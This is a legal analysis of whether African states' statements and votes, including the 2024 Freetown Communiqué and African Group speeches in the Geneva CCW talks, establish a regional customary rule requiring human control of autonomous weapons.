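# African states on human control of autonomous weapons: the Freetown Communiqué, the Geneva talks and the UN votes

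## What would make human control a rule of African customary law

African states have pressed for limits on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person stepping in. In April 2024, West African states called for a treaty in a communiqué from Freetown, Sierra Leone. African states have also spoken as a group in weapons talks in Geneva and voted for UN resolutions in New York. They are partly worried that people will lose control over the use of force.

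No treaty settles whether African states already owe one another a legal duty to keep people in control of autonomous weapons or only want one. But states can also bind themselves without a treaty, by following a general practice that they accept as law. Lawyers call this customary international law, or custom for short, and it can apply within a single region. An African rule of human control would be a regional custom.

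### The talks, the weapons and the word "control"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW, and the parties asked it to report to their Review Conference in 2026. In New York, the UN General Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament. All UN members sit on it, and it sends draft resolutions to the full Assembly by majority vote. The two forums provide different evidence of customary law, because a recorded vote shows each state's position, while a consensus text can leave it unclear what each state accepted and why.

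No treaty defines an autonomous weapons system. The closest thing to an agreed description is in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), a draft that the group's chair keeps revising. The December 2025 version describes a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still fits the description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if its user intends only to damage objects or cause injury. The states agreed to the description provisionally, on the understanding that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does, and they can still change it or exclude some systems later.

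Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase has no agreed legal definition, but its core meaning is that people understand and influence a use of force enough to judge it and answer for it. In a May 2025 statement, Human Rights Watch accepted that control need not be absolute but wanted people to exercise it at the time of the attack. A commander has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as circumstances change quickly, and cannot do this by setting limits long before the attack. A kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it.

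Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. A human within a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations. The people responsible should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements so that they can anticipate and control the effects. The system should operate within a defined perimeter and only against military objects. It should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, and either someone should be able to deactivate it in time or it should be able to disable itself.

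These are different demands. The draft describes control as "needed" to comply with the law of armed conflict and introduces the measures with "should", but it flatly prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. Human Rights Watch objected that an earlier version left out human rights law, ethics and police use. Anyone who asserts an African rule has to say which of these things the rule requires. Two governments that both endorse "human control" may agree on little else if one means a decision at the moment of attack and the other means a geographical limit fixed the week before.

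### The two elements

The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, describes custom as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies and develops international law for the UN General Assembly, gives detailed guidance on applying those words in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The General Assembly took note of the sixteen Conclusions and annexed them to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018). This did not make them binding, but states and courts widely follow the method they describe.

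The method requires separate proof of state practice and of opinio juris, the belief that law requires, permits or forbids the practice. Belief without practice is "mere aspiration". States also follow some practices only as usage, without that belief, and the International Law Commission gives the example of red carpets for visiting heads of state.

Diplomatic letters, official statements, laws, court judgments, conduct in treaty negotiations and conduct around UN resolutions all count as practice, as does the deployment of weapons on a battlefield. No form of practice automatically outranks the others. An African vote in New York is therefore practice in the full sense, and a joint statement in Geneva can be too. But a state's practice must be assessed as a whole. If its diplomats argue for human control while its army acquires weapons that work without it, its contribution to any general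 practice may shrink. Across states, the practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though small lapses don't disqualify it. No fixed period is required, but some time must pass, since the Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom".

A prohibition makes the first element hard to establish, because states comply mostly by not doing something. An army that has no autonomous weapons cannot use them, whatever its government believes the law requires. The International Law Commission counts inaction only where a state deliberately abstains. It cites the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that abstention creates custom only if states are conscious of a duty to abstain. The Commission adds that practice which burdens a state is more likely to reflect acceptance of law, and forgoing a weapon the state could not buy anyway is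 very little burden. It would be far better evidence if a government could obtain such a weapon and refused it on stated legal grounds.

The clearest proof of opinio juris is an express public statement that customary law permits, requires or forbids the conduct. States can make such statements alone or jointly, in multilateral debates, in court pleadings, in protests against other states or in response to proposals for codification. Official publications such as military manuals, government legal opinions, national judgments and treaty provisions can also serve as evidence. The evidence must rule out other motives, because a state that acts out of courtesy, for convenience or political advantage, or only because a treaty obliges it to, does not show that it thinks custom binds it. A considered statement by a senior minister normally outweighs a casual one by a junior official.

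Silence can count as acceptance, but the International Law Commission sets two conditions. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, usually because the practice affected the silent state's interests, and the state must have known of the practice and had the time and ability to respond. This limits what one can infer from some African governments' silence on autonomous weapons. A neighbour's proposal for a future treaty does not yet affect anyone's rights, so a government can stay silent without conceding anything about present law.

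### The stricter test for a regional rule

Paragraph 1 of the Commission's Conclusion 16 defines a rule of particular customary international law, "whether regional, local or other", as one that applies only among a limited number of states. Paragraph 2 requires "a general practice among the States concerned that is accepted by them as law", and this acceptance must be "among themselves".

The group can be a continent, a sub-region or as few as two states. States with a common cause or interest could also form one, wherever they are. The group could plausibly be African, since the International Law Commission recalls that the International Court of Justice has spoken of custom "limited in its impact to the African continent". The Court said this in a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali about colonial boundaries, but went on to find that African states were applying a general rule.

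The International Law Commission calls the test for particular custom, which includes regional rules, stricter than the test for general custom, although practice outside the region doesn't count. For a general rule, broad and representative acceptance with little objection is enough, and a state can stay outside it only by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. For a particular rule, practice must be consistent among all the states to which the rule applies, and each of them must have accepted it as law. A claim about the whole continent therefore needs evidence from some fifty-four governments, while a claim about West Africa needs evidence from far fewer but would establish a rule only for that region.

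The leading case on regional custom came from Latin America. After a failed military rebellion in Peru in October 1948, the Colombian ambassador in Lima gave asylum to Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a party leader whom Peru wanted to prosecute. Colombia argued that, as the state granting asylum, it could decide alone that his offence was political, and that its decision bound Peru. It relied partly on a custom peculiar to Latin American states. The International Court of Justice (1950) required Colombia to prove this custom by showing a "constant and uniform usage" that expressed a right of the state granting asylum and a duty of the other state.

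In the *Asylum Case* (1950), Colombia cited extradition treaties as evidence of the alleged rule, but these dealt with a different matter. It also cited asylum conventions, but some did not contain the rule and Peru had not ratified the ones that did. It listed many cases in which embassies had granted asylum and governments had respected it, but it could not show that anyone had invoked the rule in those cases, or had followed it as a duty rather than for "reasons of political expediency". The judges found the practice and official views too contradictory to show a uniform usage. The International Court of Justice rejected Colombia's argument on this point by fourteen votes to two, according to its summary of the judgment.

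Two further findings by the International Court of Justice bear on Africa. The Court held that even if some Latin American states did share such a custom, it could not bind Peru, which had repudiated it by declining to ratify the conventions that first contained the rule. Peru had not needed to campaign against it. Each side also produced old official papers that contradicted the other's present case, including communiqués from Peru's foreign ministry, but the Court refused to give any of them decisive weight.

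Colombia failed to meet this standard, but Portugal met it in part in 1960. Portugal claimed a right to cross Indian territory to reach its two enclaves there, Dadra and Nagar-Aveli. India replied that two states were too few for a local custom. The International Court of Justice (1960) disagreed, and found that private persons, civil officials and ordinary goods had passed freely for more than 125 years, under British rule and then under independent India. Both sides had accepted that practice as law, so Portugal had a right of passage for those people and goods.

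Portugal had no such right for troops, armed police and weapons, because they had needed permission. Portugal pointed to twenty-three crossings its soldiers had made without asking in the 1880s, but its governor-general had assured the British in 1890 that Portuguese troops never crossed without permission. Portugal also argued that permission had always been granted. The International Court of Justice thought this made no difference, since a power to refuse is a "negation of passage as of right". The same reasoning applies to human control. If a government regards keeping a person in charge of every strike as a policy it may drop when it likes, its army can follow that policy for decades without creating a duty.

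### How much a UN resolution can prove

African states' votes are the easiest part of their conduct to count, so the legal weight of General Assembly resolutions matters. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 12, a resolution cannot create custom by itself, but it can be evidence of custom, especially when it purports to declare existing law, and it can encourage a practice that later becomes law. The Commission advises looking first at the exact wording, then at the debates, the explanations states gave for their votes, and the size of the majority. If practice is absent or inconsistent, a resolution does not prove that a rule exists.

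The strongest authority for treating votes as evidence of customary law is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua*. Nicaragua had sued the United States over its use of force and its support for armed opponents of the Nicaraguan government. An American reservation kept the Court from applying the UN Charter directly, so it had to apply customary law. It held that one may deduce opinio juris (states' belief that a practice is legally required), "with all due caution", from states' attitudes to certain General Assembly resolutions. Consent to the text of the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations could amount to acceptance of the rules in it. But the Assembly had declared the principles in that text to be "basic principles" of international law. The judges also noted that the United States had called an earlier resolution on intervention "only a statement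 of political intention and not a formulation of law", but had made no such remark about the 1970 text.

Under the same judgment, declarations alone cannot establish a customary rule. The two parties largely agreed on the law about the use of force, but the International Court of Justice held that their shared view was not enough without confirmation from practice. A rule can survive imperfect practice, and may gain strength, if states generally follow it and treat departures as breaches or excuse them by exceptions within the rule. So an African government that used an autonomous weapon and then insisted that an officer had been in control throughout would lend the rule some support.

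Ten years later the Court gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in a situation closer to the African one. The Assembly had asked states every year to conclude a convention prohibiting the use of these weapons. The Court found that these requests showed "the desire of a very large section of the international community" to move towards disarmament, as Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* records, but it did not find a rule. In the passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the obstacle was the tension between an emerging opinio juris and states' continued reliance on nuclear deterrence. Opposition from military powers outside the region would not count against a claim of African custom, but a resolution asking for a prohibition would still express only a desire for one, whichever states voted for it.

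### What a call for a treaty proves

The same doubt applies to every African call for a binding instrument, because states seldom ask for a rule they believe they already have. In *Asylum*, the International Court of Justice drew this inference about the Montevideo Convention of 1933. States had thought it necessary to write Colombia's alleged right into a new convention, which seemed to the Court to indicate that they regarded it as a new rule. The Court rejected Colombia's argument that the convention merely codified existing custom, because no more than eleven states had ratified it and its preamble stated that it modified an older convention.

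But states often write down law that already binds them. Under Conclusion 11, a treaty may codify an existing customary rule, crystallise one that is emerging, or give rise to a new one later. In *Nicaragua*, for example, the International Court of Justice found that the UN Charter expressed principles on the use of force that already existed in custom. The court also observed that a state may accept a treaty rule partly because it wants the institutions that come with it. A government could likewise believe that the law already demands human control of autonomous weapons and still want a treaty for its definitions, inspections or complaints procedure.

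Both points are sound, so a call for a treaty is ambiguous on its own. That ambiguity defeats a claim of African custom, because under *Asylum* the party that relies on a regional rule must prove it. To support such a claim, the call needs words that connect it to existing law.

A statement that customary law already forbids attacks outside meaningful human control, and that a treaty should restate the ban and add verification, would be evidence of opinio juris. So would the use of "reaffirm" or "recall" with a legal duty as its object. A call to "establish" a prohibition or "fill a gap" would be evidence against it. "Humans must retain control" is ambiguous because the "must" may be moral, political or legal, so its meaning depends on the surrounding sentences.

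Agreeing that autonomous weapons are subject to the law of armed conflict would not by itself establish an African custom of human control. Nearly every government will agree to that, and the GGE on LAWS draft has a paragraph to that effect, but it restates existing law on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. One can argue that those duties already imply human control, and the International Law Commission allows cautious deduction from broader rules. However, that argument would lead to a duty for every state, and an African rule would add nothing. For a regional custom, African states would have to accept human control as binding among themselves even if the rest of the world did not.

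Such a rule would also bind only the African states that had accepted it. The International Law Commission notes that particular custom creates neither obligations nor rights for third states, so the rule would not restrain an outside power that sent autonomous weapons into an African war, or a foreign government that supplied them. An African government that had not accepted the rule could argue, as Peru did, that it was not bound.

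## The Freetown Communiqué of April 2024

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General urged states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in December the General Assembly asked him to collect governments' views. *S/L Hosts ECOWAS Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Fullah, 2024) reports that Sierra Leone's diplomatic mission in Geneva responded by proposing a West African meeting. The government organised the meeting, the first African conference on autonomous weapons, with the Centre for Accountability and Rule of Law, a civil society group in Freetown.

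On 4 April 2024, two weeks before the conference, Sierra Leone's ambassador in Geneva, Lansana Gberie, briefed the other ECOWAS ambassadors there. Costa Rica's ambassador, whose country had hosted a similar conference for Latin America and the Caribbean, also spoke. AYV News reported in *Freetown to host Inaugural ECOWAS Summit on Autonomous Weapons Security* (2024) that the organisers already expected a "consensus-driven outcome document". The conference's theme indicated the document's direction, ending with the words "a Path towards the Negotiation Process of a Legally Binding Instrument".

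### What the speakers proposed

In his *Keynote Address* on 17 April, President Julius Maada Bio (2024) said that Sierra Leone had convened the meeting with the aim of "forging a regional position". He wanted West Africans to help shape global norms and not be "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them". His main security worry was that insurgents, terrorists and criminals would obtain weapons that are easy to copy and transfer. He also said that new technology should not disrupt legal and ethical norms "developed over the centuries", which assumes that existing law matters here. But he proposed a treaty as the remedy, and he never mentioned human control. As a head of state's prepared speech, the address is good evidence of Sierra Leone's view, but Bio treated the regional position as something the delegates still had to create.

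Two other speakers suggested rules for West Africa itself. One was Abdel-Fatau Musah, the ECOWAS commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, who said that weapons able to attack from the air without human control were already in use. He urged the region's leaders to adopt regulations discouraging the use of such weapons there, according to Conteh (2024), in *As it Ends 2-Day Conference in Freetown… ECOWAS Adopts Communiqué*.

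The African Union (AU) sent its director of conflict management, Alhaji Sarjoh Bah. In the *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah* (2024), the AU recommended that states bring autonomous weapons under "the ECOWAS Convention" and develop a continental position. The AU also wanted Sierra Leone to use its seats on the UN Security Council and the AU's Peace and Security Council to promote regulation.

He presumably meant the 2006 convention on small arms and light weapons. Under this treaty, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024) describes it in a report on a later ECOWAS meeting, members must prohibit arms imports, but a government can ask ECOWAS for an exemption for self-defence, law enforcement or peace operations. ECOWAS can refuse if the weapon belongs to a prohibited category or might reach armed groups. An exemption lasts a year, and ECOWAS can renew it only after the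 other members confirm that they do not object. ECOWAS states started with a moratorium on small arms and later converted it into binding law. If they had added autonomous weapons, each member would have owed the others a legal duty under the treaty, though not under customary law. The Freetown delegates left this proposal out of their communiqué, along with Musah's.

### Who took part

Neither the communiqué nor the press coverage lists the states that attended. *Sierra Leone hosts first regional conference on autonomous weapons* (2024), a report by Sierra Leone's foreign ministry published in ThisDay SL, describes a two-day "workshop" with "ECOWAS Foreign Ministers" and experts. Conteh names only two foreign ministers, Timothy Kabba of Sierra Leone and Mamadou Tangara of The Gambia. *Sierra Leone Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect*, by Article 36, a British campaign group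 whose director spoke on an expert panel, mentions government officials, heads of regional institutions and civil society organisations. It is unclear whether the other delegations were led by ministers or by officials with much less authority to speak for their governments.

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced on 28 January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS with immediate effect, according to a United Nations report on the region. The ECOWAS treaty requires a year's notice, so all three were still legally members in April. The published accounts of the Freetown conference do not mention them, and nothing shows that they took part.

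The absence of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger from other meetings suggests that they stayed away. Their defence chiefs missed an ECOWAS meeting in Abuja that August (Aleke, 2024, *Again, Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger Shun ECOWAS Committee of Chiefs of Defence*). Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Cape Verde and Togo missed it too, so this is weak evidence on its own. But those four attended the September meeting on the law of armed conflict that the ICRC describes, while the other three were absent again. By March 2025 the three had left ECOWAS, and the remaining defence chiefs were working on a new security strategy to fill the gap they left (ThisDay, 2025, *Again, Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso, Snub ECOWAS Chiefs of Defence Staff Meeting*).

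The communiqué therefore can't support a claim of regional custom against these three governments without proof that they joined it. Even for the other twelve members, such a claim would first require evidence of which ones attended.

### What the delegates wrote

ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024) has a long preamble and four commitments. The phrase "meaningful human control" appears three times, always in the preamble. The delegates use it once when recalling a 2021 resolution of Africa's human rights commission and once when recalling a 2021 African Group statement in Geneva. They also use it to express their own worry that autonomous weapons could use deadly force without this control, which they call "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations".

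This sentence is the communiqué's best evidence for an existing rule requiring human control. It mentions obligations that states already have, and if an army cannot meet them without human control, it arguably has a duty to keep that control. But the delegates called control "critical for upholding" obligations, which makes it a means of complying with other rules. They did not call control itself an obligation or write that an attack without it would be unlawful. A duty derived from the general law of armed conflict would also not be specifically West African.

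Elsewhere in the preamble, the delegates describe a gap in the law. They blame "inadequate international regulation" of arms for worsening the region's conflicts, and they expect autonomous weapons to spread "in the absence of specific international regulation". They recognise a need to strengthen humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law "by establishing new legally binding rules". They call the specific prohibitions new and never say that human control was already compulsory, although "strengthen" can be read as a sign that existing law already covers these weapons, as it surely does in general terms.

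The four commitments say still less about present law. The delegates commit:

- to support "urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument", with prohibitions and regulations, in accordance with international law and ethical principles;
- to strengthen regional cooperation and advance common positions that contribute to the global effort;
- to promote dialogue with international organisations, civil society, academics and others;
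- to endorse "the process of working towards the emergence of a common regional position".

None of these four commitments mentions human control or obliges a government to refrain from developing, buying or using an autonomous weapon, or to keep a person in charge of one. A state could order such a weapon without breaking any of them, as long as it kept supporting treaty talks.

The last commitment is awkwardly drafted. The delegates pledge to work towards the "emergence" of a "common regional position", which implies that the position does not yet exist. But the text adds "as articulated in the communiqué adopted at this conference" and refers to "its implementation", so it can also be read to mean that the communiqué already contains the position and only its implementation remains. Gberie, whose mission had initiated the conference, seems to have thought the position still had to be developed.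 *Bio commits to addressing autonomous weapons challenges* (Kamara, 2024) reports that he told journalists after the adoption that the conference would help forge a regional position.

The proposal was not specifically African. The delegates took note of earlier declarations from Latin America and the Caribbean and of the Secretary-General's call to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. Article 36 described international opinion as converging on that structure. The West African element lies mostly in the reasons, such as the region's experience of trafficked arms and armed groups. *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (2024), an interview published by Global Issues, adds the hope of stopping the most militarised countries from extending their dominance. These are good reasons to want a treaty, but they don't show that any government already felt legally bound.

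### Who adopted it

Campaigners and journalists described the adoption differently. In *ECOWAS member states call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings, reported that ECOWAS itself had adopted the communiqué. Conteh wrote that it set out ECOWAS's position on using autonomous weapons in the sub-region, although it contains no rule on their use there. In *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots attributed the adoption to the member states rather than the organisation. Kamara wrote, more precisely, that the delegates and Sierra Leone's deputy foreign minister had adopted it together.

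The communiqué opens with "We, representatives of ECOWAS Member States" and carries no signatures. ECOWAS takes decisions through its Authority of heads of state and its Council of Ministers, and its Commission is the executive. The communiqué came from a conference of delegates, and none of the three bodies appears to have endorsed it afterwards. Musah's presence shows that the Commission took an interest, but a commissioner does not adopt a meeting's conclusions for ECOWAS by speaking at it.

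The communiqué still counts as state practice because it is a joint statement by government delegates. If the Authority had endorsed it, anyone could have attributed it to each member's head of state. Without that endorsement, it is evidence of the practice of Sierra Leone, very probably The Gambia, and other delegations that the text does not name. Endorsement would not have changed the wording, so even a unanimous ECOWAS summit would only have called for new rules.

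### Resolution 473

The communiqué's main African legal reference is to Resolution 473, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* of artificial intelligence, robotics and other new technologies. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted it in February 2021. The Commission is an AU body with eleven members, based in Banjul, The Gambia. It interprets the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights and hears complaints of violations, as Biometric Update explains in *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa*.

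Most of the resolution concerns civilian matters such as privacy, disinformation, work and imported technology. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asks states to keep the development and use of AI compatible with the Charter, to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect, and to work towards a legal framework. It also asks the AU and regional bodies to prepare regional regulation. It appeals to states to keep all technologies with "far reaching consequences for humans" under meaningful human control, and says this "emerging norm" should "be codified as a human rights principle".

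The commissioners address weapons in the preamble, where they recall their General Comment 3 of 2015 on the right to life. They wrote there that any autonomy a machine has in choosing human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". This is more direct than anything in the Freetown commitments, and it interprets the African Charter, which almost every African state has ratified. If the interpretation is right, those states have a duty of human control under the Charter, and that duty does not depend on a regional custom. But the commissioners wrote "should", and their general comments guide states without binding them.

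In Freetown the delegates recalled that the resolution had drawn attention to "the need for meaningful human control over autonomy in weapons systems", but they did not repeat the phrase "emerging norm". This passage was the obvious place for governments to say that such a norm existed or was forming, and they chose the weaker word "need". Even calling the norm "emerging" would not have meant claiming that it was already law.

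The African Commission cannot supply the missing acceptance. African governments elect its members, but the members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from their home states, so their texts are not state practice. The texts can collect evidence of state practice or prompt governments to respond, and those responses do count as state practice. The communiqué is a cautious response of this kind from some West African governments.

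The study promised in the resolution has taken years. The African Commission circulated a draft, the *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), with chapters on the right to life and on peoples' right to peace and security. Its opening part stresses that Africa plays only a marginal role in developing these technologies and depends on imports. The published records of the Commission's eight sessions from May 2025 to July 2026, ending with the *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session* (2026), do not list the study among the documents adopted. The Commission did adopt a study on climate change in that period, according to its *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026).

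Dersso, the commissioner in charge of the study, has gone further than the resolution. *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025), sent to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, lists "the responsibility for exercising human control" among existing international legal standards. This comes close to the statement needed to support a claim of customary international law. But it comes from an independent expert, in a closing list, without any example of a state that accepted the responsibility as law.

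### After Freetown

Five months after the conference, eleven ECOWAS states met in Abuja for their annual review of the law of armed conflict. According to the ICRC, the two topics of the session on weapons were explosive weapons in populated areas and ECOWAS policy on arms transfers. The organisers did not include autonomous weapons in that session, although it would have been a natural occasion to turn the Freetown text into regional policy.

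Sierra Leone pursued the subject mainly at the UN. In May 2025 states held two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, and Kabba spoke at the opening alongside the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists Sierra Leone again, with Zimbabwe, in a session on regional conferences, and Nigeria in three sessions. It lists no other West African state and no speaker for ECOWAS or the African Group, although Algeria, Egypt, Malawi and South Africa spoke for themselves. A year after Freetown, two West African governments were arguing their own cases in a forum where a common regional position would have been useful.

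The African Union has moved towards a continental position on AI as a whole. Its Peace and Security Council consists of member states, so its decisions are better evidence of what governments think than the African Commission's are. On 13 June 2024 the Council's *Communiqué* (2024) ordered two common African positions, one on the humanitarian law that governs AI in armed conflict and another on AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. The Council mentioned neither autonomous weapons nor the Freetown conference held eight weeks earlier.

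The second of these positions was still unfinished on 16 April 2026, when ministers on the African Union Peace and Security Council asked officials to speed it up. The Council's *Communiqué* (2026) also advocated AI regulation aligned with humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control". African governments had thus put the phrase into a continental decision, which the Freetown Communiqué had not done. But they used it to describe frameworks they wanted to develop, and they applied it to AI generally.

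The Council can state existing law when its members agree on it. On 29 January 2024 the Council unanimously adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace, with sections on sovereignty, the use of force and humanitarian law, according to the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. African governments have produced nothing comparable on autonomous weapons. In June 2026, when drones had become "weapons of choice" in several African conflicts, Dersso and Habu were still urging the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons in *From Optimism to AI Realism*.

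## African Group statements in the Geneva weapons talks

The African Group made a statement on autonomous weapons in Geneva in April 2018, six years before the Freetown conference. The statement used stronger legal language than delegates chose in Freetown or the Group used in August 2026.

### The statement of April 2018

On 27 March 2018, the African Union and African states held a seminar in Geneva on cooperation over autonomous weapons. A GGE session opened on 9 April, and South Africa spoke for the African Group that day, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The session's official report (United Nations, 2018) also lists South Africa as the Group's speaker.

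The Group found it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant, and against public conscience" for people to let machines decide who lives or dies. An undated ADR Daily article, *Killer Robots are considered weapons of mass destruction*, quotes these words and long extracts from the statement. Wareham (2018) also quotes one of those extracts, a sentence on banning weapons outside human control, and dates it to 9 April in *Report on Activities*, a campaigners' account of the session.

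The Group added a legal claim to this moral one. In ADR Daily's paraphrase, human control was a legal standard that states ought to obey fully, not a matter of goodwill. Control that fell short of the existing law on the use of force was not enough. The Group accepted either "meaningful" or "appropriate" as the word for this control, as long as legal principles defined it, including treaties and customary law "binding on all States".

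The strongest evidence for a claim of customary law in the Group's statements is its outright rejection of the idea that a government may drop human control whenever it likes. But the law the Group invoked binds every state, so the claim points to a general duty rather than an African one. The Group also asked for a ban on weapons outside human control before they existed, and for a moratorium on developing and manufacturing them until the ban. Governments that thought the law already forbade these weapons would hardly need a moratorium. The two positions are compatible if the law requires human control when an army uses a weapon but does not yet forbid building weapons that lack it, which may be what the Group meant.

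The Group also relied on the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision in the law of war that protects people under the "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. The Group wanted states to take the clause seriously when deciding what must stay under human control, but did not say that the clause had already settled the question.

The other was the African Commission's General Comment 3, which the Commission's independent members wrote but the Group described as something "African states agreed". By calling it their own agreement, the governments endorsed it, and that endorsement is state practice. However, the comment says only that machines "should" be under human control.

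It is harder to tell which governments held these views. Wareham lists eight African parties to the CCW at the session: Algeria, Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Togo and Uganda. Egypt, which had signed but not ratified the treaty, and Ghana, which had done neither, also attended. Her campaign did not assume that every member shared the Group's position, and invited each to confirm it nationally. It counted only six African states among the 26 that wanted a ban: Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe. South Africa had read out the Group's demand for a ban, but the campaign included it, along with Sierra Leone and Zambia, only on a longer list of states that wanted new law of some kind.

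### From 2021 to March 2026

The African Group spoke at least twice in December 2021. Namibia delivered its statement in the GGE on 3 December, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021). Nigeria spoke for the Group on 14 December at the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. The Freetown delegates later recalled the Group's 2021 position as a request for a treaty to ensure meaningful human control. Like other calls for a treaty, this request leaves open whether a duty to ensure such control already exists.

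Nigeria was blunter in its national statement that month, warning that losing meaningful human control "could ultimately spell the supremacy of machines over humans" and that states must prohibit these weapons (Acheson 2021, *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 8*). It was predicting what would happen without a prohibition. Earlier in 2021, Sierra Leone had urged states to work towards a binding framework and bring the African Commission's Resolution 473 "to fruition", in the words of Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework*. Both countries treated human control as something still to be achieved.

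Sierra Leone and Nigeria did much of this work outside the African Group. Sierra Leone belonged to a bloc of ten with Palestine, the Philippines and seven Latin American states, and Nigeria had joined by December. Any custom that grew out of this bloc would be its members' custom rather than an African one.

By March 2026 the GGE was working through the chair's rolling text. The African Group's statement at that month's session highlighted its support for a legally binding instrument, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. During the week, the number of states willing to negotiate from the text rose from just over 40 to more than 70. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, attributes the rise partly to the African states.

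The same week, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Cameroon took the opposite side on the last day, listing human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle among the points on which it saw agreement forming, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the closing meeting. It treated handing life-and-death decisions to a machine as a question of "moral and legal responsibility", but did not say what the law requires.

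### What Algeria read out in August 2026

The GGE's final session opened on 31 August 2026, and Algeria, speaking for the African Group, was the first to speak on the draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) includes the full statement in its automatic transcript for that day. Algeria said, "Equally fundamental is the requirement to maintain human judgment and control".

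The context suggests that the "requirement" for human control is one already in the draft. Algeria had just said that the Group attached particular importance to the draft's combination of prohibitions and restrictions, and it then called human control "equally fundamental". The Group was most likely naming the parts of the text it wanted negotiators to keep.

Algeria then said that human judgement should precede and inform control, so that decisions on the use of force remain subject to "meaningful human involvement". It added that measures covering a weapon's design, development and use should give effect to this "principle" and are essential for complying with international law. The Freetown delegates had given control the same purpose.

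Algeria's plainest statement of present law is that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". This is correct, because only people, states and other legal persons can owe legal duties. It is also uncontroversial. Ukraine told the same meeting that responsibility for obeying the law of armed conflict cannot pass to machines, and the United Kingdom said that the human, not the system, exercises legal agency. But a commander can be fully responsible for a weapon that nobody can recall after launch, so the principle does not establish a duty of control.

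The Group also asked that the new measures not constrain "the lawful development, acquisition and use of technologies" that states need for security and defence. In 2018 it had sought to protect related technology only for "peaceful and civilian purposes", and had asked for a halt to work on the weapons themselves.

Because the reservation is limited to what is "lawful", it does not protect a weapon that works without human control if the law already requires that control. But the Group did not say this, and a government that wanted to buy an autonomous weapon could quote the sentence to defend the purchase. Since the Group was asking to keep military options open, the sentence is poor evidence that its members accept human control as binding on themselves.

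| Statement | Human control | Basis | What the Group wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018, read by South Africa | A legal standard and not a matter of goodwill | Existing treaties and custom, the Martens Clause and morality | A ban, a moratorium until then, and a binding instrument |
| 2021, as the Freetown delegates recalled it | Meaningful human control | A future treaty | A treaty to ensure that control |
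| March 2026 | Support for a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | A future instrument | A legally binding instrument |
| August 2026, read by Algeria | A "fundamental" requirement, with "meaningful human involvement" in decisions on force | The draft, and compliance with existing law | Negotiations on "an instrument", with room for lawful defence technology |

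The Group wanted human control and a new instrument throughout. By August 2026, however, it had replaced its call for a ban on all weapons outside human control with the draft's mix of prohibitions and restrictions. It no longer mentioned the moratorium, the Martens Clause, General Comment 3 or customary law. It had also dropped the words "legally binding", which may have been tactical, because the GGE's mandate was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

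The chair had asked delegations to skip general statements and keep to the draft, so Algeria had little reason to restate the Group's view of the law, and these omissions do not amount to a retraction. But the case for a customary rule rests on one speech from 2018, which the Group did not repeat when states were settling the wording on control.

### Whom the Group speaks for

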